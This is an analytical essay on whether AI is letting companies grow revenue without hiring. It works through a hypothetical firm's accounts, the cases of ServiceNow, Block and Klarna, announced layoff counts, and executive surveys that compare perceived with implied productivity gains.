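Headcount rose 52% at the most exposed companies and 36% at the least exposed, which also doesn't fit the claim that companies are growing without hiring. PwC included only companies with at least $50 million of revenue and data for both the start and end of the period. This excludes companies that closed, so both growth figures are probably higher than for businesses in general.

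PwC's most striking number is 163%. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), a press release, attributes productivity gains of that size to "super-star companies" most exposed to AI. The report itself describes them as the top 20% of exposed companies, apparently ranked by productivity growth. The fastest-growing fifth of any group has grown fast, so the number shows only that results vary widely. If PwC's figures are simple averages across companies, the other 80% must have averaged growth of only about 1% since 2018:

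(33.5% − 0.2 × 163%) / 0.8 ≈ 1%

In that case, a small minority of companies produced nearly all the growth in the most exposed quarter, and the figures don't show that those companies used AI more heavily.

### How to test a single company

An analyst with access to one company's records can correct for many of these problems. The analyst measures the change in revenue per employee since the last full year before the company bought much AI, then subtracts each part of the change that has another cause.

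Suppose the example firm had 1,000 employees and $300 million of revenue before it bought AI. Two years later, it reports $378 million and 1,050 employees. Revenue per employee has risen 20%, from $300,000 to $360,000, and the chief executive credits AI.

**Acquisitions.** During those two years, the firm bought a small company with 50 employees and $30 million of revenue. Excluding that company, the firm has $348 million of revenue and 1,000 employees, and its revenue per employee rose 16%. Listed companies usually disclose the revenue of large acquisitions, but often not their headcount.

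The firm charges 6% more than it did two years ago. Dividing $348 million by 1.06 gives $328.3 million at the old prices, which reduces the rise to 9.4%. The firm's own price lists are the best source for the price increase. An outsider can use an official industry price index if the firm's prices moved roughly in line with it.

Contractors equivalent to 40 full-time workers now do work that employees used to do. Revenue per worker, counting both employees and contractors, is up 5.2%. An outsider who can't count the contractors can use value added per employee instead.

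Before the firm bought AI, 200 people in its software business brought in $500,000 each, and 800 in its service business brought in $250,000 each. The software business has since grown to 240 people, and the service business has stayed the same size. If revenue per worker in each business hadn't changed, this workforce would bring in $320 million. It actually brings in $328.3 million at the old prices, so workers within each business bring in only 2.6% more on average. The rest of the 5.2% rise in the firm's revenue per employee, also at the old prices, came from the shift towards software.

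| After each adjustment | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker | Rise over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $378 million | 1,050 | $360,000 | 20% |
| Without the acquisition | $348 million | 1,000 | $348,000 | 16% |
| At the old prices | $328.3 million | 1,000 | $328,300 | 9.4% |
| With contractors | $328.3 million | 1,040 | $315,700 | 5.2% |
| With the old business mix | – | – | – | 2.6% |

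The remaining 2.6% still includes growth that would have happened without AI. To estimate that growth, the analyst makes the same adjustments for firms that spend little on AI. These firms should have been about the same size as the firm before it bought AI, with similar revenue per employee and growth. If their revenue per employee rose 1.5%, the firm did about 1.1% better. If the firm was already outgrowing them by 0.5% every two years before it bought AI, only 0.6% is left.

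That is much less than the 1.7% the firm needs to keep its margin while spending $2,068 per employee. On these figures, AI has probably lowered its margin, despite a reported 20% rise in revenue per employee.

The firm's actual margin has nevertheless gone up. Suppose average pay has risen 5% to $126,000, the contractors cost $4.8 million and other purchases are still half of revenue. Without the acquisition, the firm then spends $126 million on pay, $4.8 million on contractors, $174 million on other purchases and $2.1 million on AI. That leaves $41.1 million of its $348 million in revenue, an operating margin of 11.8%, up from 10%. Margins, like revenue per employee, have to be compared with those at similar firms. If margins at the firms without much AI rose by 2 points over the same period, the example firm fell slightly behind them.

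Small errors can change the answer. If the firm's prices really rose by 5% instead of 6%, the part left for AI is about 1.5% instead of 0.6%, and the spending comes close to paying for itself. Few firms know their average price rise to within one percentage point, especially if their products have changed. The analyst can check the result by repeating the whole procedure on each of the similar firms, treating it as if it had bought AI. If the amount left over ranges from −3% to 3% at firms that bought hardly any, 0.6% and 1.5% could both be due to chance, and the analyst needs more years of data or more firms that use AI.

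## How to check a company's plan to grow without hiring

Outsiders seldom have the price lists, contractor numbers and comparison group used to test the example firm. They usually have an executive's statement and the accounts the company publishes later. Those are enough to check whether revenue grew while headcount didn't, and what happened to the margin, but working out how much AI contributed is much harder.

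### Four kinds of statement

Executives make several different claims about AI and staffing, and each needs its own evidence.

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Hiring freeze | Number of people hired each month, including contractors |
| Forecast of flat headcount | Headcount at the start and end of the period, with and without acquisitions |
| Layoff attributed to AI | Which tasks AI took over, who does the rest, and whether the company later rehires |
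| Reported saving | The same costs before and after, minus what the company spent on AI |

A firm with a hiring freeze shrinks as people leave. If the example firm starts with 1,000 employees and 8% leave each year, it has 920 after one year and about 846 after two. To keep its headcount flat, it would have to hire about 80 people a year or gain them by buying other companies. AI may also save money without changing headcount, for instance by letting the firm drop a contractor.

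Layoffs are the hardest to check because the company has to show that AI can do the work, not just hope that it can. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests a useful first question: does the plan name the work that AI will change? If it doesn't, the plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

### The procedure

1. Write down the plan in the executive's own words, with its date, the period it covers and whether it includes acquired staff.
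2. Take headcount, revenue and operating margin from the last annual report before the plan and from every report since. Many US companies give headcount only once a year, so a claim made in July may be impossible to check until the following winter.
3. Look for labour costs that headcount misses. Stock-based pay is in the cash flow statement. Companies seldom disclose what they pay contractors and outsourcing firms, but purchased services that grow faster than sales are a warning sign.
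4. Remove acquisitions, including their staff, their revenue and the one-off costs of buying them.
5. Compare the result with the two or three years before the plan.
6. Find out whether the company gives a figure for AI's share, how it calculated that figure and whether it deducted the cost of the AI.

Many technology companies promote an adjusted profit that leaves out stock-based pay. A company that stops hiring and gives its remaining staff more shares can report a rising adjusted margin while its margin under standard US accounting rules falls.

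### ServiceNow

McDermott plans for ServiceNow to start 2027 with about as many employees as it had at the start of 2026, even after absorbing acquisitions. "As you have attrition in the company, you don't have to backfill it," he said, according to The Mainstream's *ServiceNow CEO says AI gains will limit hiring as productivity rises*. Readers can check this by comparing the 29,187 employees ServiceNow had at the end of 2025 with the figure for the end of 2026, which should be in its next annual report.

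Some accounts treated the plan as an achievement early in the year. *ServiceNow's AI-Driven Efficiency* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated article based on a social media post, called over 20% growth with no added staff "concrete evidence" of what AI can do. The article appeared on 14 March, ten weeks into the year.

If ServiceNow's headcount ends the year level despite the 3,500 people from acquisitions, the rest of the company will have shrunk by 12%. Attrition doesn't explain all of that drop, since ServiceNow also cut several hundred jobs, a "low single-digit" percentage of its workforce, according to People Matters' *ServiceNow cuts several hundred roles as CEO targets flat headcount in 2026* (2026).

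Revenue has grown as claimed so far. Third-quarter revenue was $4.11 billion, up 20.5% from a year earlier, although some of that growth came from acquired companies. But ServiceNow (2025) had reported 22% growth for the same quarter of the previous year, when it was still hiring. Its headcount rose by fewer than 3,000 in 2025, or about 11% at most, so revenue per employee was already growing by roughly 10% a year before the plan began. Only growth in revenue per employee above that rate is new, and acquisitions account for part of it.

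Operating margin fell to 9.5% in the third quarter from 17% a year earlier, a drop that 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes to acquisition-related charges. Operating profit was therefore about a third lower, even though revenue was a fifth higher. ServiceNow's detailed second-quarter accounts (2026) make it possible to remove some of those charges.

| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
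| Revenue | $3,215 million | $3,987 million |
| Operating profit | $358 million | $162 million |
| Operating margin | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Depreciation and amortisation | $172 million | $407 million |
| Stock-based pay | $499 million | $652 million |
| Margin before those two costs | 32.0% | 30.6% |

Amortisation spreads the price of things like acquired technology over several years, so it jumps after a large purchase. Adding back amortisation, depreciation and stock-based pay removes most of the fall in margin, but the margin still doesn't rise. The last row still includes deal fees, severance and the costs of the acquired businesses, so the older business may have done better than that row shows. But these accounts don't yet show the higher margin that flat headcount should bring.

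Net profit fell further, by about 45% to $277 million in the third quarter. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* ("ServiceNow plunges over 24% after results") attributes that quarter's disappointing earnings to lower interest income and the cost of debt from buying the security company Armis. Operating margin excludes both items.

Fortune (2026) reports that ServiceNow claimed $500 million of "annualized AI-driven value" in 2025, of which $100 million was savings in operating expenses. The company expects to save another $200 million in 2026. The total of $300 million is about 1.9% of the subscription revenue it forecasts for 2026, so even if the savings were fully realised, they would be easy to miss in the margin. Stock-based pay rose by $230 million in the first half of 2026, more than the extra saving expected for the whole year.

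The $300 million saving is also smaller if ServiceNow hasn't deducted what it spends on AI for its own staff. At $9,600 per employee a year, Ramp's October figure for the top 10% of firms, that spending would be about $280 million, nearly all of the saving. At the $3,470 per employee that professional and business services firms planned to spend, it would be about $100 million.

### Block

Block, the US payments company that owns Cash App and Square, cut more than 40% of its staff early in 2026. In August, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI was helping the company build and release products faster despite the cuts, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

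Block's third-quarter results look like a success. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that revenue rose 10% to $6.72 billion, gross profit rose 22% to $3.23 billion, and adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million. Spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) ("Fintech giant's quarterly gross profit hits $3.2 billion") concludes that AI and automation are making up for the missing staff.

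Block's gross profit was about $580 million higher than a year earlier, and its adjusted operating income was about $440 million higher. The other costs in that measure must therefore have risen by roughly $140 million, even though Block had far fewer employees. Higher sales can account for the whole increase in profit, while the job cuts kept costs from rising further. Spending on product development, where coding tools should matter most, fell by only about $80 million.

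Most of the extra sales came from lending. Cash App's consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion, and 24/7 Wall St. credits the lending business with almost all of the rise in adjusted profit. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also point to Cash App and steady consumer spending. A lender can make bigger loans without hiring many more people, whether or not it uses AI. Some of those borrowers will default later, and loan losses are already rising.

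Revenue per employee is nearly useless in a case like this. With 40% fewer staff, it would have risen 67% even if Block's sales had stayed flat. With 10% sales growth, it is up about 83%. A company that had cut too many staff would report the same increase until customers began to leave.

The restructuring also cost about $495 million. The reduction in quarterly product development spending would take more than six quarters to cover that, though savings in other departments will shorten the time. Block has shown that it can grow for several months with a much smaller staff, but not that AI now does the work of the people who left. Evidence for that would include counts of products released, system failures and customer complaints from before and after the cuts.

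### Klarna, Salesforce and customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shrank from about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely by not replacing people who left. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that putting cost first had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

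Most of Klarna's customer service agents worked for outsourcing firms. Replacing them with AI reduced what Klarna paid those firms but not its own headcount, and bringing back outside agents wouldn't increase its headcount either. An analyst who tracked only the number of employees could therefore miss both the saving and its reversal.

Two US software companies had different results from using AI in customer service. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that the company had cut its support team from 9,000 people to 5,000 after introducing its AI product Agentforce. ServiceNow's support team was as big as before, even though AI was handling about 75% of customer cases without human staff, according to Fisher (2025) in *ServiceNow Hasn't Cut Its Customer Service Headcount, Despite Deflecting 75% of Cases*.

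If every case took the same time and the number of cases stayed the same, ServiceNow's team would have had three-quarters of its time free. More likely, AI handled the quick questions, or the team met growing demand or took on other work. Salesforce's team of 5,000 means a smaller payroll only if the other 4,000 people left the company instead of moving to another department.

Other companies have also reversed job cuts, as Klarna did. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Headcount Reset* (2026) summarises a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 leaders at companies that use AI agents. About 80% of the companies had cut headcount, but the cuts didn't correlate with the return on their AI investment, and some companies had to rehire. An analyst should therefore keep looking for rehiring, including through outsourcing contracts, for at least a year or two after a cut.

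### Slower plans at Walmart and Procter & Gamble

Walmart said in September 2025 that it expected to keep about 2.1 million employees over the next three years while its sales grew. Its previous three annual reports had also put the workforce at about 2.1 million. Walmart was already growing without adding many staff, so a continuation of that trend would be weak evidence that AI had an effect.

Growing without hiring is also much easier for a retailer than for a fast-growing software company. A retailer whose sales rise only as fast as its prices can keep its headcount flat without any gain in productivity. Headcounts are also rounded, so Walmart could add or lose tens of thousands of employees and still report 2.1 million.

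Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said in November 2026 that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, with automation as a main reason. That is about 5% to 9% a year over four years, which a company can often achieve largely by not replacing people who leave or retire. The first check is whether the remaining staff make as many goods as before. If they make fewer, contract manufacturers could be making the rest.

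### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

Employers attributed 20,992 of the job cuts announced in November, or 28%, to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs surge 16-fold in November"). They attributed a larger share, 33%, to market and economic conditions. Cuts attributed to AI reached 142,393 for the year, or 21% of all announced cuts, and 214,218 since Challenger began tracking AI separately in 2023.

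Challenger records the reason the employer gives for each cut. As Human Resources Director points out, this isn't an independent measure of the cause. The figures also count announced cuts, and a company can change its mind before anyone loses a job.

A few large announcements can dominate the monthly figures. Employers had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI by the end of July, which leaves about 8,700 for August through October. November's total was more than twice that. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, more than any other industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the states with 15,790. This suggests Procter & Gamble's plan makes up much of the November jump, even though it will take until 2030 to carry out.

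AI's share of announced job cuts rose because cuts attributed to AI increased 160% from the same period of 2025, while total cuts fell 41%. More than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped 92%. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share this year would have been about 12% instead of 21%.

Even taken at face value, 142,393 jobs are about 0.1% of US private-sector employment. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data don't show AI replacing workers "en masse". She is right about total employment, but AI could still have large effects on particular jobs, such as those of young workers in the most exposed occupations.

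### What Fortune 500 companies report

Annual reports are a second source on why companies cut jobs. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) analyses the annual reports of 475 large US companies. Just over half reported restructuring, which cost $49.4 billion in severance, but fewer than 10% of those companies mentioned AI or automation in connection with it. Orgvue linked 73% of the changes to ordinary aims such as cutting costs and simplifying the organisation.

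Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits if companies believe that staffing decisions need careful analysis. Its figures come from public documents that others can check, but some of its conclusions go beyond what the figures support.

It calls the idea that companies are shrinking their workforces a "myth" because the Fortune 500 added more than 36,000 employees. But technology companies added 105,000, so all other industries combined must have lost about 69,000.

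Last year, 23% of the companies increased revenue with fewer staff, while 40% increased both revenue and headcount. More than a third of the companies in those two groups therefore grew without adding staff, apparently with little help from AI. Such growth is fairly common, so it isn't remarkable for an executive to achieve it for a year.

Revenue grew 12.2% at the companies that added staff and 6.8% at those that reduced them, which Orgvue takes as evidence that hiring is the better path to growth. But growth probably caused much of the hiring, because companies with rapidly growing sales need more people. Revenue per employee can also rise more at a company whose total revenue grows more slowly. For example, if one company grows 12.2% with 8% more staff and another grows 6.8% with 3% fewer, revenue per employee rises about 4% at the first and 10% at the second.

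Orgvue also argues that growing with fewer staff is unsustainable, because only 7% of companies did it two years in a row and 2% did it three years in a row. Chance alone would give similar numbers, since if a random 23% of companies did it each year, about 5% would do it two years in a row and 1.2% three. The actual figures are slightly higher, so a company that has grown this way once may be a little more likely than others to do it again.

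These reports mostly cover 2025, before many of the cuts that employers have attributed to AI. Companies also don't have to explain in detail why they restructured, and "organisational simplification" could include replacing some work with AI. The small number of mentions is good evidence that AI wasn't the main official reason for restructuring in 2025, but it may still have played a part.

### Whether executives overstate AI's role

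Executives have several reasons to give AI too much credit. Investors may welcome a layoff that sounds like technical progress but punish one that sounds like the result of weak sales or past overhiring. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that hasn't yet replaced anyone. *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%* (Ellison, 2026) quotes Kharazian's advice to "be skeptical" of chief executives who blame layoffs on AI.

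Some executives are also selling AI. When ServiceNow reported its second-quarter results, its chief financial officer, Gina Mastantuono, said that most businesses are still looking for a return on AI and that ServiceNow is "the platform delivering it". McDermott has presented the company to customers as an example of how to work more efficiently. Block recently launched Builderlab, a product based on AI tools it had developed for its own staff. Salesforce sells Agentforce. Saying that they do more with fewer people helps all three companies advertise their products, whether or not it is true.

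Others reply that public announcements understate AI's effect, because companies can save labour without laying anyone off. If a ServiceNow employee resigns and isn't replaced, Challenger doesn't count a job cut. The Danish firms that adopted AI hired fewer people but didn't lay off more, which is what we would expect if companies were saving labour this way. Companies may also keep quiet about AI to avoid alarming their staff.

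Both arguments can be right, because one is about layoffs and the other is about jobs left unfilled. Suppose a company lays off 100 people and blames AI for all of them, when AI replaced the work of only 30. It also leaves 200 vacancies unfilled, 60 of them because of AI. The published count of jobs lost to AI is 100 and the true number is 90, so the two errors nearly cancel out. If the company laid off no one but left the same vacancies unfilled, the published count would be zero and the true number would be 60.

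Nobody can add up the second kind of effect from public data, because companies don't publish how many vacancies they have closed or why. A company that wants to prove its claim could list the vacancies it closed by department, name the tasks that AI took over, and give the tools to some teams before others.

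## What executives report, and what their own figures imply

Several central banks now ask executives how AI has affected productivity and staffing at their firms. Executives have less reason to exaggerate in a confidential survey than in front of investors, but their answers are still estimates, and someone who overrates AI in public may do so in private too. One survey allows a partial check because it includes separate questions about productivity, revenue and employment, and each executive's three answers should be consistent.

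### How the test works

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 US financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. They asked how AI had affected output per worker at the executive's firm over the past year. The answer is the perceived gain. They also asked how AI had affected revenue and employment, which gives the implied gain:

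implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

Executives answered by choosing a band: "little to no change", 1% to 5%, 5.1% to 10% or more than 10%, with matching bands for decreases. Baslandze and colleagues, who list the bands in their internet appendix, count "little to no change" as zero and use the midpoints of the next two bands, 3% and 7.5%.

Suppose the finance chief of the example firm says that AI raised revenue by 1% to 5%, left employment unchanged and raised output per worker by 5.1% to 10%. The implied gain is 3% and the perceived gain is 7.5%. With the same 1,000 employees, the implied gain adds $9 million in revenue, which is $13.5 million less than the $22.5 million that the perceived gain would add.

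Both estimates of the gain are based on the executive's own opinion of what AI did, so the test can show that the answers disagree but not which one is right.

### What the executives answered

| | 2025, reported | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean perceived gain | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Mean implied gain | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Median perceived gain | 0% | 3% |
| Median implied gain | 0% | 0% |

Perceived gains were larger than implied gains in all four industry groups in both years. Implied gains for 2026 were largest in finance and in services that employ many graduates, at over 2%.

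Baslandze and colleagues also give the median implied gain expected for 2026 as 1.62% for small firms and 2.41% for large ones. These figures are almost certainly means, because they average 1.8% across the sample and the appendix gives an overall median of zero.

Whether AI pays for itself depends on which answer is right. At the example firm's average pay of $120,000, a gain of 0.6% would cover AI spending of up to $720 per employee a year, and a gain of 1.8% would cover up to $2,160. The median firm in this survey planned to spend less than half of $720 per employee in 2026 ($258 at firms with 500 or more employees and $357 at smaller ones), so either gain would cover it. The Atlanta Fed's mean for 2025 was about twice $720, which only the larger gain would cover.

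The executives also reported that AI had barely changed labour costs per worker or other operating costs in 2025. Those at large firms credited AI with about 1% more revenue. With 1% more revenue and unchanged costs, the example firm's margin would rise from 10% to 10.9%, or to 10.4% if its purchases grew in line with sales. A rise that small could easily go unnoticed in the flat margins of the S&P 493.

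### How much of the gain comes from capital

Baslandze and colleagues use growth accounting to separate capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker, from total factor productivity. The method starts from a standard equation for a firm's output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponent α says how strongly output responds to capital, so if α is 0.3, 1% more capital raises output by 0.3%. Dividing both sides by L and taking changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes, gives:

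change in ln(Y/L) = α × change in ln(K/L) + change in ln A

The α term is capital deepening, and the change in ln A is the remainder. The researchers set α at 0.4 for manufacturing and construction, 0.2 for services that employ fewer graduates, and 0.3 for finance and other services.

On average, executives in the sample expected AI to raise their firms' capital by about 0.8% in 2026 and lower employment by about 0.1%, which would raise capital per worker by 0.9%. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives 0.27 percentage points, or about 15% of the 1.8% implied gain, which matches the share that Baslandze and colleagues report. When they instead estimated the new capital from firms' AI spending, the share was 16% for 2025 and 24% for 2026.

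During the 1990s computer boom, by contrast, capital deepening and total factor productivity contributed about equally. Firms bought their computers then but mostly rent AI now. Subscriptions, services and training make up 54% of AI spending at large firms and 65% at small ones. In *AI, productivity, and work*, a summary for general readers, Baslandze and colleagues compare this to "renting intangible capital" from the technology companies that own it.

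The remaining 85% includes more than efficiency, because the researchers measure output by revenue. Revenue per worker rises when a firm raises prices, and the researchers don't subtract the cost of rented AI. Suppose revenue per employee at the example firm rises 1.8%, or $5,400, and half of that goes on other purchases, leaving $2,700. If the firm spends $2,068 per employee on AI, value added per employee rises by only $632, or 0.4%. If it spends $357, the rise is 1.6%. For a heavy spender, the implied gain can be several times the true gain in productivity.

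### Which firms expect to gain

Firms that wanted AI mainly for sales reported larger gains. Where executives rated new or better products as a very important reason for buying AI, the implied gain was 0.8 percentage points higher than at other AI buyers in 2025, and 1.2 points higher for 2026. Where they gave that rating to reaching or serving customers, the differences were 0.8 and 1.1 points. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs had no clear advantage.

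This fits growth without new hiring better than AI replacing staff, since the gain comes from selling more with roughly the same people. Large firms may differ. In results that give more weight to firms with more employees, those aiming to cut labour costs had a 2.2-point higher implied gain for 2026. Using AI to cut waste raises profit but not the implied gain, so the measure also favours firms that use AI to sell.

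### Whether spending more brings more

The implied gain was 1.0 percentage point larger in 2025 at firms that had invested in AI than at firms that hadn't, and 1.8 points larger for 2026. Among firms that had invested, those that spent more had only slightly larger gains. Baslandze and colleagues conclude that adopting AI matters more than spending more on it.

The 1.0-point difference between firms that had invested in AI and those that hadn't is just the gain that executives at the investing firms reported, so it can't confirm that they were right. About 58.5% of the firms had invested by 2025, and 58.5% of 1.0 is roughly 0.6, the mean for the whole sample. Executives at the other firms must therefore have credited AI with almost no gain, as we would expect, since their firms hadn't invested in it.

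The finding about spending is more useful. Among firms that invested, doubling the AI budget went with a 0.28-point higher implied gain for 2026, and with no statistically significant difference in 2025. The extra gain needed to pay for doubling the budget depends on where the firm starts:

| Yearly AI spending per employee | Extra gain expected | Extra gain needed to keep the margin |
|---|---|---|
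| From $200 to $400 | 0.28% | 0.17% |
| From $2,068 to $4,136 | 0.28% | 1.7% |

If average pay is $120,000, doubling the AI budget pays for itself only if the firm currently spends less than about $330 per employee. On these figures, a typical firm could afford to spend somewhat more, but a firm that already spends thousands of dollars per employee would need a much larger return than executives expect.

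This is only a rough guide. The researchers used each firm's total AI budget, so part of the pattern could reflect firm size. The survey also included few heavy spenders. About 8% of the small firms that planned to invest, and 4% of the large ones, expected to spend more than $5,000 per employee in 2026, so the results provide little evidence about companies where every engineer runs several coding agents.

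### A larger survey finds smaller effects

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. About nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and a similar share said it had not affected employment. Averaged over all firms, executives reported that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% and left employment almost unchanged.

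The same executives expected much more from the next three years. The researchers also surveyed about 3,000 US employees, who disagreed with the executives about jobs.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in all four countries | up 1.4% | down 0.7% |
| US executives | up 2.25% | down 1.2% |
| UK executives | up 1.9% | down 1.4% |
| US employees | up 0.9% | up 0.5% |

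Executives in the four countries therefore expect to use about half of the productivity gain to produce more and the other half to employ fewer people. Output would grow without new hiring, but by less than 1% over three years.

The average gain that US executives expect by late 2028 would cover about $2,700 of yearly AI spending per employee at the example firm's pay. That is more than the $2,068 per employee that firms planned to spend in 2026. But that plan was a 50% increase over 2025, and two more years of such growth would raise spending to about $4,650 per employee in 2028.

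Only 9% of US executives in the larger survey, by Yotzov and colleagues, reported any effect on productivity in three years, while at least a quarter of those in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues reported a gain in one year. The samples differ, and the larger survey gives bigger firms more weight, but the wording of the questions probably also helps explain the gap. Yotzov and colleagues asked about "the volume of sales per employee", and Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker. An executive whose staff write reports faster but sell no more could truthfully report no effect in the first survey and a gain in the second.

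### What executives expect for jobs

Baslandze and colleagues estimate that AI will reduce US employment by slightly under 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from 262,000 to 741,000. More than half of the cuts would be in services that employ many graduates, and another fifth in finance. Large firms expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% on average, while small firms expected it to increase theirs by 0.08%.

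Half of the executives wrote that AI would not replace any roles at their firm. Executives expected the share of staff in routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, and skilled technical work to grow.

A drop of 502,000 jobs is far more than the 142,393 cuts that employers had announced and attributed to AI by the end of November. The two numbers are compatible if most of the drop comes from employers leaving vacancies unfilled. UK executives told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction they expected would come from hiring fewer people. If the same were true in the US, about 167,000 of the 502,000 lost jobs would come from people leaving or losing their jobs, which is fairly close to the announced total.

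In March 2026, Barrero and colleagues asked US executives how AI would affect hiring over the next 12 months. They expected it to reduce hiring of college graduates by 0.8% and of people without degrees by 1.1%. Professional and business services firms expected to hire 1.8% fewer people without degrees. Manufacturers expected to hire 1.0% fewer graduates, and retailers and wholesalers expected to hire 1.2% fewer graduates.

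A 1% fall in hiring is much smaller than a 1% fall in headcount. If the example firm hires 80 people a year, a 1.1% fall in hiring is less than one person. Barrero and colleagues asked about hiring levels but describe some of the answers as changes in demand for workers, so it isn't certain which the executives had in mind.

They think these estimates exaggerate job losses across the economy, because the survey leaves out companies that don't exist yet and the extra spending that higher productivity would make possible. That is a fair point about total employment, but it doesn't affect the forecasts for the surveyed firms.

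Danish payroll records suggest that executives may instead underestimate the effect at their own firms. Bonin and colleagues found that, two years later, employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 6% further below its earlier growth path than employment at non-adopters. Executives in the four-country survey expect AI to lower employment by 0.7% in three years. The whole Danish gap was at small firms, but small firms in the US survey expected AI to add a few jobs. Either something besides AI slowed hiring at the Danish firms, or executives don't think of an unfilled vacancy as an effect of AI. The records can't settle this because they don't show why a firm didn't hire.

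### Why perceived gains exceed implied gains

Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason for the gap between perceived and implied gains is delay, as in a J-curve. Staff may already work faster while still learning to use AI, and the revenue arrives later. As evidence, they note that the perceived gain for 2025 closely matches the implied gain for 2026 in all four groups of industries.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the 2026 figure is a forecast the same executives made at the same time. It shows that they expect revenue to catch up, which they would also expect if they were simply optimistic. They also expected the perceived gain to reach 3.0% in 2026, so the gap would stay at 1.2 points that year and total 2.4 points over the two years.

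Some of the missing gain could be better quality that customers don't pay extra for. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reports that in the European Central Bank's June survey, 56% of workers who used AI said they completed more work and 47% said it improved quality. US finance chiefs also thought AI had made customers slightly more satisfied. If a firm answers its customers' questions better but charges the same, its revenue doesn't reflect the improvement. Revenue can also miss the gain if the firm makes more but competition forces it to cut its prices. In both cases the perceived gain could be accurate, but the implied gain would be the better guide to profit.

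Optimism probably also plays a part. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and executives are further from the work than those developers were. Finance chiefs see sales figures every month but seldom have any measure of output per worker, so they can more easily be wrong about productivity than about revenue. According to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. Companies now mention AI more often when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), so executives may also credit it with improvements that have other causes.

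The answer bands could create a gap between reported and implied productivity gains even if every executive answers accurately. Suppose AI raises a firm's revenue by 0.9% and lowers its headcount by 0.9%. Both changes are under 1%, so the executive answers "little to no change" to both questions, and the implied gain is zero. But output per worker has risen about 1.8%, so the executive reports a productivity gain in the 1% to 5% band, which counts as 3%, three points above the implied gain.

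Baslandze and colleagues recalculated the gains using the lower end of each band, then the upper end, and perceived gains were still larger. This doesn't fix the example above, because the small changes in revenue and headcount still count as zero. But the bands can't explain every gap. If AI doesn't change headcount, revenue and output per worker should rise by the same percentage and be in the same band, unless prices change.

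The difference between the two surveys suggests that many executives do see faster work that hasn't led to more sales. That supports delayed revenue or better quality as explanations over mere optimism among executives. But we would see the same difference if employees took the saved time as leisure or spent it on work that nobody buys, in which case sales would not rise later either.

### Data that would separate the explanations

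The most useful data would come from following firms whose executives reported large perceived gains in 2025 and comparing them with similar firms whose executives reported none.

| Explanation | What later data should show |
|---|---|
| Delayed revenue | Revenue per employee grows faster at these firms in 2026 and 2027 |
| Better quality | Revenue doesn't catch up, but complaints and defects fall and more customers stay |
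| Optimism | Neither revenue nor quality improves more than at the similar firms |
| Coarse bands | The gap shrinks when executives give exact percentages |

If revenue follows perceived gains by about a year, the mean implied gain should also reach roughly 3% in 2027. Actual revenue and headcount would be better evidence than another opinion survey. Yotzov and colleagues already match their UK survey to company accounts, so this may be easiest to check in the United Kingdom. The bands are the simplest explanation to test, because researchers could ask a random half of the surveyed executives for exact figures.

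Baslandze and colleagues have published their code and part of the US data, the anonymised answers of about 600 respondents. Other researchers could easily use these to count how many of the gaps are small enough for the bands to explain.

Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' past forecasts of sales growth with what happened a year later. When one firm expected 10 percentage points more growth than another, it ended up with only about 5 points more. A single firm's forecast is therefore unreliable, but the average isn't necessarily too high, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Nobody has yet checked forecasts of AI's effect in this way, which is harder because company accounts don't separate the revenue that AI brought in.

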